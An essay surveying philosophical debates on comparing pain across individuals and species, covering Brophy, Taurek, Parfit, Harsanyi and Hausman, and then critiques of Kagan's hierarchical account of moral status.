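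Part of her complaint is that "pleasure", "pain" and "interest" often don't fit what creatures do. A blackbird outside her window was wearing himself thin to feed his young, and she thought it silly to wonder whether he was experiencing pleasure or pain. She may be right about the blackbird, but there is much less room for doubt about an animal with a crushed leg. Her main argument doesn't depend on this anyway, because it would still apply if everyone knew exactly what the blackbird felt. It goes roughly like this:

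1. Pleasure and pain occur only in living things, and life comes only in "discrete individual parcels".
2. To weigh one individual's pleasure against another's pain, there has to be something that links the two.
3. One chooser's preference can link them. If I like you more than him, I also like him less than you.
4. Utilitarians replace the chooser's preference with the pleasure and pain of all concerned, and these have no such link.
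5. So utilitarians have nothing to weigh with. However much bliss I feel, it has no effect on the pan that contains your agony.

My bliss doesn't reduce your agony, but that doesn't show that the two can't be weighed against each other. A bag of flour in one pan of a balance doesn't make the bag in the other pan any lighter, and the balance still compares them because a beam joins the pans. So Brophy must mean that nothing joins separate subjects in the way the beam joins the pans. This could mean that nobody feels the combined total, that one subject's gain can't make up for another's loss, or that nobody can measure both on one scale. One could accept any of these claims and reject the others.

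The link Brophy does allow is also weak. A man devoted to his dog might prefer saving it to saving a stranger's child, but we would learn about him from that preference, not about the dog or the child. If a chooser's preference were the only possible link, "matters more" could only mean "matters more to someone".

### Nobody feels the total

C. S. Lewis imagined two people sitting side by side, each with a toothache of intensity *x*. He wrote that one can say the total pain in the room is 2*x*, but nobody is suffering 2*x*. He concluded that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. The philosopher Derek Parfit quotes this passage in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) while criticising a better-known argument by John Taurek.

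In that argument, a rescuer has a drug that can save either one man, David, or five other people. Most of us would save the five. Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count*, would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, even if it were fifty against one. He would save five valuable objects rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares what happens to people because each of them cares about it, and none of the five loses more because the other four die too. Similarly, he says, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

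Parfit replies that people who add up pains think many small pains could together be as bad as one large pain, not that they are the same thing as one. Taurek seems to accept this within a single life, where fifty headaches might be worse than one migraine even though nobody feels all fifty at once. Parfit asks why, if a sum of suffering has to be felt by one person, it doesn't also have to be felt at one time. If it did, a year of toothache would be no worse than its worst moment. Parfit also denies that tossing a coin is the way to show equal concern, because if each person counts equally, more people count for more.

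Parfit seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute makes little difference to whether a human matters more than a mouse. The painkiller case involves one human and one mouse, so it requires no adding, and Taurek objects only to adding. He tells us to compare what one person will suffer with what any other single person would suffer, and he is willing to call one person's pain many times more intense than another's. He therefore needs a scale that covers more than one subject, just as Singer does.

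Taurek's view would matter where the numbers are unequal. If the choice were between agony for one person and mild discomfort for ten thousand mice, someone who adds up harms across individuals might favour the mice. Taurek would compare the person with one mouse at a time, much as Regan did with his million dogs.

### Nobody is compensated

I accept the pain of a dentist's drill because I also get the relief afterwards, a reason I would not have if the relief went to you. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, admitting that one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness, and that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears as add the two together.

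John Rawls made this into one of the best-known objections to utilitarianism. In *Classical Utilitarianism*, an excerpt from *A Theory of Justice*, he criticises the theory for relying on an impartial spectator who sympathises with everybody. This spectator feels everyone's gains and losses as if they were his own, so he can trade your loss for my gain just as a prudent person gives up a pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow. But no actual person gets both the loss and the gain. Rawls therefore says that utilitarianism fails to take seriously the distinction between persons, and philosophers now call this the objection from the separateness of persons.

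In 1981 Brophy reviewed a history of Victorian attitudes to animals for the London Review of Books, and complained that its author never questioned whether a benefit to humans was a fair exchange for animals' agony. She asked whether it would be justifiable to torture a thousand animals for a reasonable chance of a treatment for a hundred sick people, and then whether it would be justifiable to torture a hundred people to find a treatment for thousands. Most people would refuse the second, and she thought "my species" was no better a reason than "my race" for treating the two cases differently.

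The lack of compensation is a serious reason not to hurt one being for the benefit of another, whatever their species. But it doesn't show that nobody can compare their pains, just as a bag of apples can be heavier than a bag of pears. It also doesn't help decide who should get the painkiller. Nobody is hurting anyone in that case, and whoever goes without the dose, human or mouse, gets nothing in return, so the lack of compensation favours neither. A rescuer can treat the one in worse pain without claiming that the other gains by it.

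Taurek raises a more radical doubt, which might also lie behind Brophy's argument. When people say that five deaths would be worse than one, he asks for whom they would be worse. They would be worse for each of the five, but David's death would be worse for David, and Taurek can't give a satisfactory account of what it would mean for an outcome to be worse without being worse for someone in particular. Similarly, giving the dose to the human is better for the human and worse for the mouse, and perhaps nothing more can be said about which outcome is better.

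Parfit answers that Taurek can't say this and also hold, as he seems to, that our only ordinary moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse than the alternative. Together, these views imply that, apart from special obligations such as promises, we have no moral reason to prevent anything, even a disaster that was bad for everyone. Parfit suggests a more modest view for those who dislike trading one person's agony for many small benefits. They can say that the urgency of a claim doesn't always correspond to how bad the outcome is, and put one much greater harm ahead of any number of much smaller ones, though they would still have to know whose harm is greater.

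### Nobody can measure both

Suppose a human and a mouse are both in pain, and each has a ten-point scale from the worst state it can be in to the best. There is only one dose of painkiller, which would raise the human by 6 points or the mouse by 8, each on its own scale. Who would benefit more depends on how much a point on the mouse's scale is worth relative to a point on the human's.

| Value of one mouse point, in human points | Mouse's relief, in human points | Human's relief | Who gains more |
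|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Mouse |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 6 | Human |

The rescuer who wants to do the most good should help the mouse if the two scales match, but the human if ten mouse points equal three human points.

The mouse's own preferences can't show which row is right. Suppose a full dose is worth 8 points to the mouse, half a dose 4 and a warm nest 2. Multiplying by 0.3 turns these into 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6. The mouse still ranks the full dose first and the nest last, and the full dose still does twice as much good as the half. Its attitude to risk doesn't change either. If it was indifferent between half a dose for certain and an even chance of a full dose or nothing, it still is. So a lifetime of watching the mouse or the human choose wouldn't reveal the exchange rate. An unmarked thermometer can be compared with a marked one in the same water, but nobody can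 put the same pain into a mouse and a human to compare them.

The economist Lionel Robbins made a similar argument about people in 1932. He said that introspection doesn't enable one person to measure what is going on in another's mind, and economists became very wary of comparing people's satisfactions. Mises Wire, a magazine sympathetic to banning such comparisons from economics, concedes that Robbins did not dismiss them as meaningless in a 1938 article. Brophy seems to make the stronger claim that there is nothing to measure, not just that we are unable to measure it.

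Whether there is anything to measure depends partly on what makes a life go well. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) explains why comparing subjects is especially hard if a good life consists in getting what one prefers. On that view, the only basic facts are each subject's preference ranking, and nothing obvious connects one ranking with another. Hedonists can appeal instead to similarities between brain states. If a mouse's pain and a human's involve similar processes in similar circuits, there may be a fact about which is more intense, even if nobody can yet discover it.

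So Brophy's objection is stronger against the preference view that Singer developed in *Practical Ethics* than against the hedonism he adopted later. But the hedonist's answer is less convincing when brains are less alike. It is easier to believe that there is such a fact about a human and a mouse than about a human and an octopus, and this is a difficulty for estimates of different animals' welfare ranges.

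Different moral theories also need different comparisons. John Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) separates comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain. A utilitarian needs to compare only gains. If we added 100 to every number on the mouse's scale, the dose would still be worth 8 points to the mouse, and the utilitarian's decision wouldn't change. Someone who thinks we should help whoever is worst off needs to compare how well off each one is, and the extra 100 could change who counts as worst off. We might know that the mouse is in a far worse state than the human without knowing which of them the dose would help more.

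### Being in another's position

Harsanyi pointed out that people compare one another's satisfactions all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will usually consider which friend would enjoy it most. He thought philosophers and economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, and he proposed a way to make sense of such comparisons.

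He proposed that we can have preferences about whose position to be in. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers to eat meat and Laurence prefers to eat fish. These are ordinary preferences. But Makena may also prefer eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call this an extended preference. Unlike an ordinary preference, it ranks one person's situation against another's.

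Harsanyi writes the idea as an equation:

*U*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) = *V*(*A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

Here *U*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) is how well off person *i* is with the resources *A*ᵢ. *R*ᵢ is everything about *i*'s psychology that affects this, including the effects of *i*'s genes, education and experience. *V* represents the psychological laws that determine how much satisfaction a person with given characteristics gets from given resources. Two friends may get very different amounts of pleasure from Mozart because their *R*s differ, but *V* is the same for both, so it can put both friends on one scale.

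In the painkiller case, the chooser would have an even chance of becoming the human or the mouse, with all of that creature's characteristics, and would have to decide beforehand which of them gets the dose. On the chooser's scale, 0 is freedom from pain. If the human's pain is −6 and the mouse's is −8, treating the mouse gives an average prospect of −3 and treating the human gives −4, so the chooser should treat the mouse. If the mouse's pain is only −2.4, treating the mouse still gives −3 but treating the human gives −1.2, so the chooser should treat the human. The chooser's decision would reveal something about the exchange rate that the two separate rankings leave out. It also answers Brophy in her own terms, because a single preference joins the two pans.

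However, different choosers may have different preferences. The philosopher John Broome describes an influential argument that everyone must have the same extended preferences if these are defined widely enough. According to this argument, if two choosers differ because of their upbringing, we can include the upbringing in the description of what they are choosing between. Greaves and Lederman deny that this produces agreement, even among people who are rational and fully informed.

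Daniel Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) raises a different problem, using two people called Ira and Jill. Someone might prefer to be Jill because she leads a nobler life, even though Ira is better off. Someone else might prefer to be Ira because Ira seems better off, but that person has already compared the two, so the preference can't be what makes the comparison true. Hausman grants that we know roughly how upbringing and circumstances produce people's preferences. But he argues that we would also need laws connecting those preferences to some impersonal measure of how well satisfied they are, and he thinks there is no evidence for such laws.

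Matthew Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps Harsanyi's approach but substantially revises it. In Harsanyi's version, as he describes it, a spectator ranks possible lives by imagining being the people who would live them. Adler has also asked what it could mean for Makena to prefer being Laurence, since she can't possibly be him. Greaves and Lederman don't think this is a serious obstacle, because it makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, although he could never be either.

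They still conclude that extended preferences are a poor foundation for comparing lives, because any theory built on them either contradicts what individuals prefer for their own lives, leaves a huge number of comparisons unsettled, or needs an unattractive account of how preferences make anything better.

Harsanyi's proposal is harder to use when one of the subjects is a mouse. He admitted that we know very little about the true form of *V*, and that we should expect significant errors about people whose culture is very different from ours. He doubted that he could tell whether the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. Pain is less esoteric than abstract art, so a mouse with a broken leg may be easier to understand than those admirers. But a single *V* for humans and mice would have to include laws about how different nervous systems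 produce feelings, which are the laws we would need to answer Brophy in the first place.

The mouse can't help us either, since, like Singer's horse, it presumably has no preference about being human. Harsanyi would say that a judgement can easily be wrong without being meaningless, and this seems right. His proposal is therefore more useful for explaining what we are asking about the mouse than for answering the question.

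### Scaling every life from 0 to 1

A simpler proposal is to give every subject's worst state the value 0 and its best state the value 1. A state *x* then has the value

(*U*(*x*) − *U*(worst)) ÷ (*U*(best) − *U*(worst)).

In the painkiller case, the dose is worth 0.6 to the human and 0.8 to the mouse, so the mouse should get it. Rescaling no longer changes this result. If we multiply all the mouse's numbers by 0.3, its relief falls from 8 to 2.4, but its scale also shrinks from 10 to 3, and 2.4 divided by 3 is still 0.8.

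Hausman argues that this is the only correct method for anyone who believes that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, rather than an arbitrary convention or a way of being fair to everyone. Suppose that Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preferences satisfied, so on this view neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who says that Jill's bottom is lower than Ira's must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how miserable she feels.

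The method works only if each subject's preferences have a top and a bottom, and there are facts about how far apart the steps in between are. Hausman thinks that if we know only the order in which someone ranks things, we can match just three positions between subjects: the top, the bottom and somewhere in the middle.

Hausman doesn't recommend the method. He thinks its results are so implausible that we should stop identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. The scale covers everything a subject has conceived of, so people who are good at imagining bliss score lower. A woman whose life is at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 scores 0.8. If she then conceives of a paradise worth 80, her score drops to 0.1, although nothing in her life has become worse. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply with the same main title, Ruth Weintraub thinks his arguments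 for the 0-to-1 rule fail. She adds that if he is entitled to reject a conception of welfare because it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, the same objection threatens other plausible conceptions.

The imagination problem is worse when comparing different species. A mouse presumably imagines far fewer alternatives than a human does, and few very grand ones. A sunflower seed might move the mouse a tenth of the way up its scale, while getting married might move a human who dreams of fame and immortality less than that. Simple creatures would then have the strongest claims to small benefits.

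In 2026, Vasco Grilo posted an AI-written summary of Hausman's article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hausman thought the summary was accurate. Grilo objected that under the 0-to-1 rule, taking one bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for one human. A commenter answered that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. But he accepted that the rule, combined with strict preference utilitarianism, probably gives humans and animals the same moral weight. He suspected that the problem was with utilitarianism, not the rule.

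A hedonist has little reason to adopt the 0-to-1 rule. If pain is a feeling with its own intensity, the worst pain a mouse can feel might be milder or more severe than the worst a human can feel. The rule assumes, without investigation, that every subject's range is the same length. Hausman's argument that the bottoms of the ranges must match works only if welfare consists solely in the satisfaction of preferences, which hedonists deny.

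### Torture and an itch

Most people are more certain that torture is worse than an itch than they are of any theory about welfare, and they are no less certain when the torture and the itch happen to different people. Parfit says that if we could help either of two strangers at no sacrifice to ourselves, we ought to relieve one's agony rather than the other's minor pain. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some comparisons of this kind are true. A man who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region loses far less than the child can expect to gain.

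Taurek's view gives this objection only limited support. He thinks that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a third party may also choose to save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit points out that this reasoning would also allow us to spare one stranger a minor pain and leave another in agony. He thinks Taurek mistakes a permission to put oneself first for a permission to put anyone first. Even Taurek doesn't deny that the stranger would lose more than the man, only that this always settles what a third party has to do.

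The obvious cases don't require an exact scale. Parfit says that comparisons of suffering are rough even within one life, and that there is only partial comparability. Partial comparability can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the evidence somehow showed that one mouse point is worth between 0.1 and 1.5 human points.

| Human's gain | Mouse's gain, on its own scale | Mouse's gain, in human points | Who gains more |
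|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (an itch stops) | 8 (agony stops) | 0.8 to 12 | Mouse |
| 6 | 8 | 0.8 to 12 | Unsettled |
| 9 (agony stops) | 0.5 (an itch stops) | 0.05 to 0.75 | Human |

The original case in the middle row remains unsettled, but the other two have clear answers whatever the true rate is within that range. So someone who is very uncertain about mice can still object to causing them agony to spare people trivial discomforts.

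These answers depend on the limits. If a mouse point might be worth as little as 0.01 human points, the mouse's agony might be worth only 0.08, and even the human's itch could be the larger harm. It is hard to say what justifies a higher limit. Carruthers's test of how much pain an animal would bear to reach water doesn't settle this, because it compares the animal's pain with its thirst, and both are on the animal's own scale. To compare the animal's pain with a human's, we have to assume that similar nervous systems doing similar jobs produce feelings of roughly similar strength. That is reasonable for mice, which are mammals like us, but riskier for bees. For a creature that may feel nothing at all, we can't rule out a rate of zero.

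### What the objection does to equality

Brophy's parcels are individuals, not species, so we can replace the mouse in the example with a second human and the arithmetic stays the same. Unlike a mouse, patients can rate their pain out of 10, but each uses their own scale, and one patient's 8 may be another's 5. Harsanyi says there would be no problem if everyone had the same utility function. Humans are similar enough for most of us to feel confident about everyday cases, but that similarity is a matter of degree, and other mammals are also similar to us in many ways. Anyone who readily compares human pains but says that a mouse's pain is incommensurable with ours has to explain why we can compare the pains of two strangers but not those of a human and a mouse.

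The objection is just as troublesome for people who want animals to count equally, because Singer's principle applies to equal pains, and without a common scale, pains in different subjects can't be equal. The claims that a mouse's pain counts half as much as an equal human pain and that humans feel more than mice also need a common scale. A defender of human superiority could still point out that humans plan and reason more than mice do, since that comparison doesn't need a scale of feeling. But a hierarchical view usually concerns how to weigh *equal* interests, so its defenders need a common scale as much as Singer does.

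We also shouldn't treat two pains as equal just because we can't compare them. If the human's relief and the mouse's were equal, a slightly stronger dose for the human would make the human's gain larger, and the utilitarian should then treat the human. But if there is no fact about which relief is larger, a slightly stronger dose needn't create one. Tossing a coin might be reasonable both when the gains are equal and when they can't be compared, but only in the first case would it be because they are the same size.

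In 1981 Brophy called for a protective barrier around all sentient individual animals. She wasn't trying to show that animals count for less, or that they count for the same amount on some scale. The barrier suits her objection to weighing, because someone need only know that a mouse is sentient to refuse to torture it, without comparing its agony with the benefits of the experiment. But a ban on torture doesn't settle who should get a rescuer's only dose of painkiller. If one casualty has a crushed leg and the other has a scratched paw, almost anyone would treat the crushed leg, and they would be comparing two subjects' pains.

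## Kagan's case for unequal moral status

If pains in different subjects can be compared on one scale, and a mouse and a human have equally bad toothaches, Singer would count the two pains equally, while Kagan would count the human's for more. Kagan defends this hierarchical view at length in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He calls the way people treat animals now a moral horror and doesn't mean his view to excuse it. He thinks his theory, once worked out in detail, will probably rule out eating meat and hunting for pleasure.

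### Status as a multiplier

Kagan holds that a being's moral status depends on its own psychological capacities, not its species. Some of these capacities, such as those for deep relationships or knowledge, affect how well its life can go. Others belong to agency, which is roughly having preferences and acting on them. Both kinds come in degrees, so status does too. According to Sebo's (2021) review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, one formula Kagan discusses multiplies a being's welfare by its degree of status.

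If a person's status were 1, a dog's 0.3 and a mouse's 0.02, a pain of size 10 would count as 10 in the person, 3 in the dog and 0.2 in the mouse. These weights are illustrative, and Kagan doesn't defend any particular figures. Michaelson, in his review *How to Count Animals More or Less*, complains that the book gives readers no way to work out how much more a human matters than a mouse. Kagan admits that the details are yet to come.

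Nobody could use a scale with a separate level for every small difference between minds, so Kagan expects a workable morality to have only a few levels. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, give his estimate as perhaps four, five or six. There might be one level for persons, one for near-persons, one for highly intelligent animals that aren't persons, and a few more below. ("Person" here means an advanced agent, of whatever species.)

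### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument is aimed at people who care how welfare is distributed as well as how much of it there is. He considers four principles they might hold:

- Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some to be much worse off than others.
- Prioritarians think that a benefit does more good the worse off its recipient is.
- Sufficientarians think we should first bring everyone up to a decent level.
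- Desert theorists want everyone to have the welfare they deserve.

Even a contented mouse has far less welfare than most humans, because its life lacks so many of the goods of human lives. If it has the same status as a human, all four principles seem to give it high priority for help. Kagan says that we would then have to shift resources from people in general to mice, snakes, birds and frogs, perhaps by leaving expensive cheeses out for the mice. He thinks this is absurd, and concludes that anyone who accepts one of the principles should give up equal status.

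The table illustrates the argument with invented welfare levels of 100 for a well-off human, 40 for a poor human and 2 for a contented mouse. A larger number in the table means a stronger claim to help. For equality, the number is how far someone falls below the best off. For priority, it is the value of one extra unit of welfare, taken as 100 divided by the recipient's welfare. For sufficiency, it is the shortfall from the level needed for a decent life, set at 50, and for desert, it is the shortfall from a deserved level of 60.

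| Principle | Well-off human | Poor human | Mouse with equal status | Mouse with status 0.02 | Mouse with status 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 | 60 | 98 | 0 | 80 |
| Priority | 1 | 2.5 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 10 | 48 | 0 | 3 |
| Desert | 0 | 20 | 58 | 0 | 4 |

With equal status, the mouse has the strongest claim under every principle. The last two columns adjust for status. For sufficiency, Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, quotes Kagan's proposal that a decent life for a mouse is a much lower level of welfare than a decent life for a person. Kagan also suggests that people may deserve more welfare just because they are people. The table therefore multiplies the human levels of 50 and 60 by the mouse's status. Kagan makes similar suggestions for equality and priority. For these, the table divides the mouse's welfare by its status, which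 is one simple way to apply his suggestions.

With a status of 0.02, the contented mouse has no complaint, because its decent level is 1 and it has 2. A mouse in misery at −1 would still have a claim, but it would be only 2 below its own decent level instead of 51 below the human one. Kagan wants this result because he sees no reason why distribution should matter for people but not for animals.

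The last column supports Kagan less well, because even a mouse with a status of 0.1 has a stronger claim than the poor human under equality and priority. Kagan could discount the mouse's claims again on the ground that claims from lower beings weigh less, which would make the poor human's claim the stronger one. But the figures then seem to depend on which distribution looks acceptable, when they were supposed to depend on what mice are like. The philosopher Nicolas Delon raises this worry in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that Kagan sometimes seems to reason that since we obviously aren't going to help rats, their status must be much lower than ours.

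The argument doesn't apply to a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare, because that theory includes none of the four principles. Kagan thinks it is implausible to give up all four. But the argument shows at most that equal status and fair distribution are hard to reconcile, and some readers will be more willing to give up fair distribution than equal status.

### Cheese and bed nets

Prioritarians consider the size of a benefit as well as how badly off the recipient is, and Brouwer and van der Deijl think this is enough to block Kagan's conclusion. They imagine spending $10 on either a malaria net for a poor person or an expensive cheese for a mouse. Suppose the net raises the person's welfare by 4 units and the cheese raises the mouse's by 0.15. Using the priority weights in the table, the net's weighted benefit is 4 × 2.5 = 10 and the cheese's is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. The net is therefore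 the better choice, even though the mouse has equal moral status and the cheese may do more for the mouse relative to the best life a mouse could have.

The result changes if $10 worth of cheese can do the same for twenty mice, since the total is then 150. Brouwer and van der Deijl also reply that nobody knows how to help mice very much. Cheese might disturb their habitat, making their lives safer might harm other animals, and we can't make them live much longer. If we are obliged to do only what we can do, equal status may require less of us than Kagan fears. They admit that this reply may not work for sufficientarians, who think that whoever falls below the decent level should get priority.

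They also point out that the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse, since humans can remember past suffering and dread more of it. This could be right, but Metapsychology's review, *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, suggests that some animals may sometimes suffer more than people because they can't think beyond the present.

Even if equal status did demand a lot, it is surprising that Kagan objects. His first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defended a very demanding morality and warned readers not to reject it just because they dislike admitting that they fall short.

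### Elves and sharks

Crummett thinks the stronger version of Kagan's argument concerns the inequality itself, not what we should do about it. Kagan finds it "impossible to take seriously" the idea that it is morally objectionable for mice to be worse off than us, even if nobody can do anything about it. Facts about how much we could help mice, such as by giving them cheese, don't answer this version of the argument.

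Crummett answers Kagan's argument with a comparison from fantasy fiction. Elves have roughly the same psychological capacities as humans but live many times longer. On Kagan's view, the two should have about the same status, so equality, priority and desert all seem to imply that society should heavily favour humans to make up for their short lives. Readers of these stories don't think society should do this. An elf philosopher could then copy Kagan's argument and conclude that humans must have a lower status than elves.

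A real case involves Greenland sharks, which live for an estimated three to five hundred years, and mice, which live for a year or two. Crummett supposes for the sake of argument that their minds are about equally sophisticated, and says some other pair of species would do if they aren't. If a zookeeper could either greatly improve the sharks' enclosure or slightly improve the mice's, the mice's shorter lives wouldn't seem to be a strong reason to choose them. Unequal status can't explain this, since on Kagan's view the two species would have the same status.

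Crummett thinks this is because people mind inequality much less when nature causes it than when other people do. A gap in life expectancy between racial groups is an injustice, while a gap between people with good and bad genes seems more like luck. Kagan's argument faces a problem whether or not people are right to make this distinction. If they are right, a unitarian can also say that mice are mice through no one's wrongdoing. If they are wrong, they are mistaken about the elves and may be just as mistaken about the mice.

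Kagan could avoid the objection by relying on sufficiency alone, if humans, elves, mice and sharks all have decent lives. But Kagan's theory requires us to judge whether a life is decent by psychological capacity, and Crummett doubts that we do. A human who dies at eighty seems to have had a full life, while an elf who died at eighty would seem to have died in childhood. If their capacities are the same, their baselines for a decent life should be too, and at least one of these judgements must be wrong.

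### How far to trust the intuition

The case so far depends on how absurd it seems to put mice first, and Sebo doesn't find it unacceptable. He thinks people's intuitions are biased because they underestimate what animals can feel and do, favour their own species, and know that they would have to change nearly everything about how they live if animals mattered more. Kagan could adjust his judgements about animals upwards, but Sebo points out that we would use the same biased intuitions to decide how far. He recommends relying more on general principles, such as equal consideration of interests.

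Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, compares us to an ancient Chinese emperor asked to give most of his wealth to his subjects. Even a kind emperor would have thought the request ridiculous. Ouyang takes this to be a general bias of the powerful, who tend to confuse what is right with what suits them, and expects it to be worse toward animals because the difference in power is larger and it is harder to imagine what an animal feels. Unlike mice, human subjects can also petition, strike or revolt until the powerful notice them.

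This weakens the intuition without showing that it is false. As Ouyang accepts, we can distrust the feeling that mass redistribution to mice is absurd without concluding that we should redistribute. Elmore defends Kagan by observing that animal ethicists belong to a subculture with its own entrenched, mostly unitarian ideas. Elmore also thinks that someone who reflects carefully can overcome a common bias. But the possibility that Kagan has overcome it is not enough, because his argument depends mostly on the intuition. Fischer (2019), reviewing *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, and Michaelson both note that Kagan has elsewhere warned against relying on ordinary moral intuitions, and neither finds an explanation of why he may rely on them here.

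Sebo adds that even hierarchical theorists should often put animals first, because so many animals suffer so badly and people cause so much of that suffering. If a human's status is 1 and a hen's is 0.02, and the same money could relieve a pain of size 10 in either one human or each of a thousand hens, the hens' relief would count for 200 and the human's for 10.

### Equal pains

Kagan also gives an argument for unequal status that does not involve distribution. He imagines a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and judges that relieving the human's is more important. This case is nearly the same as the painkiller case from the beginning, and it tests status only if the human and the mouse have the same amount at stake.

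Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees about the toothache but doubts that the stakes are equal. People with toothache can't concentrate on their work or enjoy their friends' company, so the human loses more than the mouse, even if the pain is the same. Lloyd therefore imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, neither expected it, and both forget it straight away. He thinks the two pains matter equally, and he would relieve the dog's if it were slightly worse.

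Kagan at first shared Lloyd's intuition about this case. He later said he was inclined to think the human's pain counted for more, though he felt this less strongly than he did about the toothache. A hierarchical theorist could say that status makes little difference to tiny harms and much more to severe ones. This is consistent, but it would be more convincing if something other than the toe case supported it.

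The stubbed toe seems the better test, because the toothache leaves so much else at stake.

### The charge of double counting

If a human would lose 60 units of welfare by dying and a dog would lose 6, unitarians already treat the human's claim to rescue as ten times as strong. Kagan also multiplies each loss by the individual's moral status. If the human's status is 1 and the dog's is 0.1, the dog's loss counts as 0.6, and the human's claim becomes a hundred times as strong. Delon objects that this counts the human's sophistication twice, once in the size of the loss and again in the weight given to each unit.

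Brouwer and van der Deijl make the same objection and add a case in which sophistication doesn't affect what is at stake. A villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, who will both forget it immediately. Brouwer and van der Deijl ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art. So Kagan's multiplier seems either to count the same difference twice or to add an irrelevant one.

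Counting something twice can be justified, but it takes a separate reason. A government that taxes high earners at a higher rate, for example, needs a further reason to add a surcharge for having a high income. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, by Jason Schukraft, uses the term "status-adjusted welfare" for welfare weighted by status. In reply to Delon, Schukraft suggested that the hierarchy could rest on features that don't affect capacity for welfare. Delon agreed that this would avoid double counting, but he couldn't see why a feature should affect how we treat a being if it has nothing to do with what can harm or benefit that being.

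Kagan can't fully accept Schukraft's suggestion, because he thinks some capacities raise status through their possible effect on welfare. The objection seems right about those capacities. Agency is a more promising basis, since a being with a will of its own might deserve respect as well as concern for its welfare. That could explain why it is worse to interfere with a person's plans than with a dog's, but it is much harder to see how agency could make a stubbed toe worse.

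### Killing a fish to stay alive

Respect for agency fits more naturally with rights, and Kagan offers a separate argument to people who believe in rights. In his example, Tom is stranded on a desert island and will starve unless he kills fish. Most people think he may kill them. But they don't think he may kill another person to save himself, so if fish have the same status as people, it seems he may not kill fish either.

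Many people who believe in rights think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose that nobody may harm a person unless the benefit is at least 1,000 times as great as the harm. If Tom would lose 500 units of welfare by starving and the fish would lose 2 by being eaten, a unitarian who applies the same multiplier to the fish requires a benefit of 2,000 units, so Tom must starve. Kagan would lower the multiplier to match the fish's status. With a multiplier of 20, the required benefit is only 40 units, so Tom may eat the fish.

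Someone could instead deny that animals have rights of this kind at all. Kagan replies that many animals probably have some degree of whatever grounds these rights, such as agency or autonomy, so they should have weaker rights rather than none. He doubts that anyone will find a property that grounds rights, doesn't come in degrees, and belongs to all people but no animals.

Lloyd is a unitarian, but he concedes that intuitions support a hierarchy of rights more strongly than a hierarchy of pains. Many people would forbid surgeons to take one healthy human's organs to save five others, but would allow the same operation on rabbits. Sebo thinks unitarians needn't simply extend the human rules to animals. Thinking about animals might also lead us to revise the rules for humans, and the right rule for both might lie somewhere in between. Sebo may be right, but a unitarian who believes in rights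 still has to answer Tom's case.

### What a being could have been

If status followed actual capacities alone, some humans with severe cognitive impairments would have about the same status as a dog. Kagan answers that status also depends on what a being can become and on what it could have been. A baby's pain counts for more because the baby can grow up to read novels. Someone left severely impaired by a car accident counts for more because, without the accident, they would still be a person in Kagan's sense. He calls them a "modal person", someone who could have been a person. These possibilities only raise a status that a being already has, so they do nothing for a creature with no relevant capacities.

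A dog might also have been a person if scientists had developed a gene therapy that gave dogs advanced minds. Kagan therefore makes modal personhood a matter of degree, depending on how different the world would have had to be for the individual to be a person. The accident victim has it to a higher degree than the dog because a slightly different journey would have been enough, without any major scientific advance.

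Kagan first proposed modal personism in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, where he said he was not confident that anyone could defend it adequately. The view faces a difficulty with humans whose impairments are genetic. If a different genome would have produced a different individual, then the impaired human could never have been a person. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), accepts that an existing person can survive with a severe impairment, but thinks it is a different matter to suppose that a person could have come into existence with an organism that never had the genes for a person's brain. Kagan is inclined to think that we could have had different genomes, though according to Lloyd he doesn't say why.

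Even if the accident victim could have been a person, it isn't clear why that should make their pain count for more now. The best explanation Lloyd can find is that bad luck shouldn't be able to deprive anyone of most of their moral status. He tests this with two equally poor children. The first child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and the second child's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but hardly anyone would say that this gives the child a stronger claim to help. It is therefore hard to see why having come close to being a person should raise someone's moral status.

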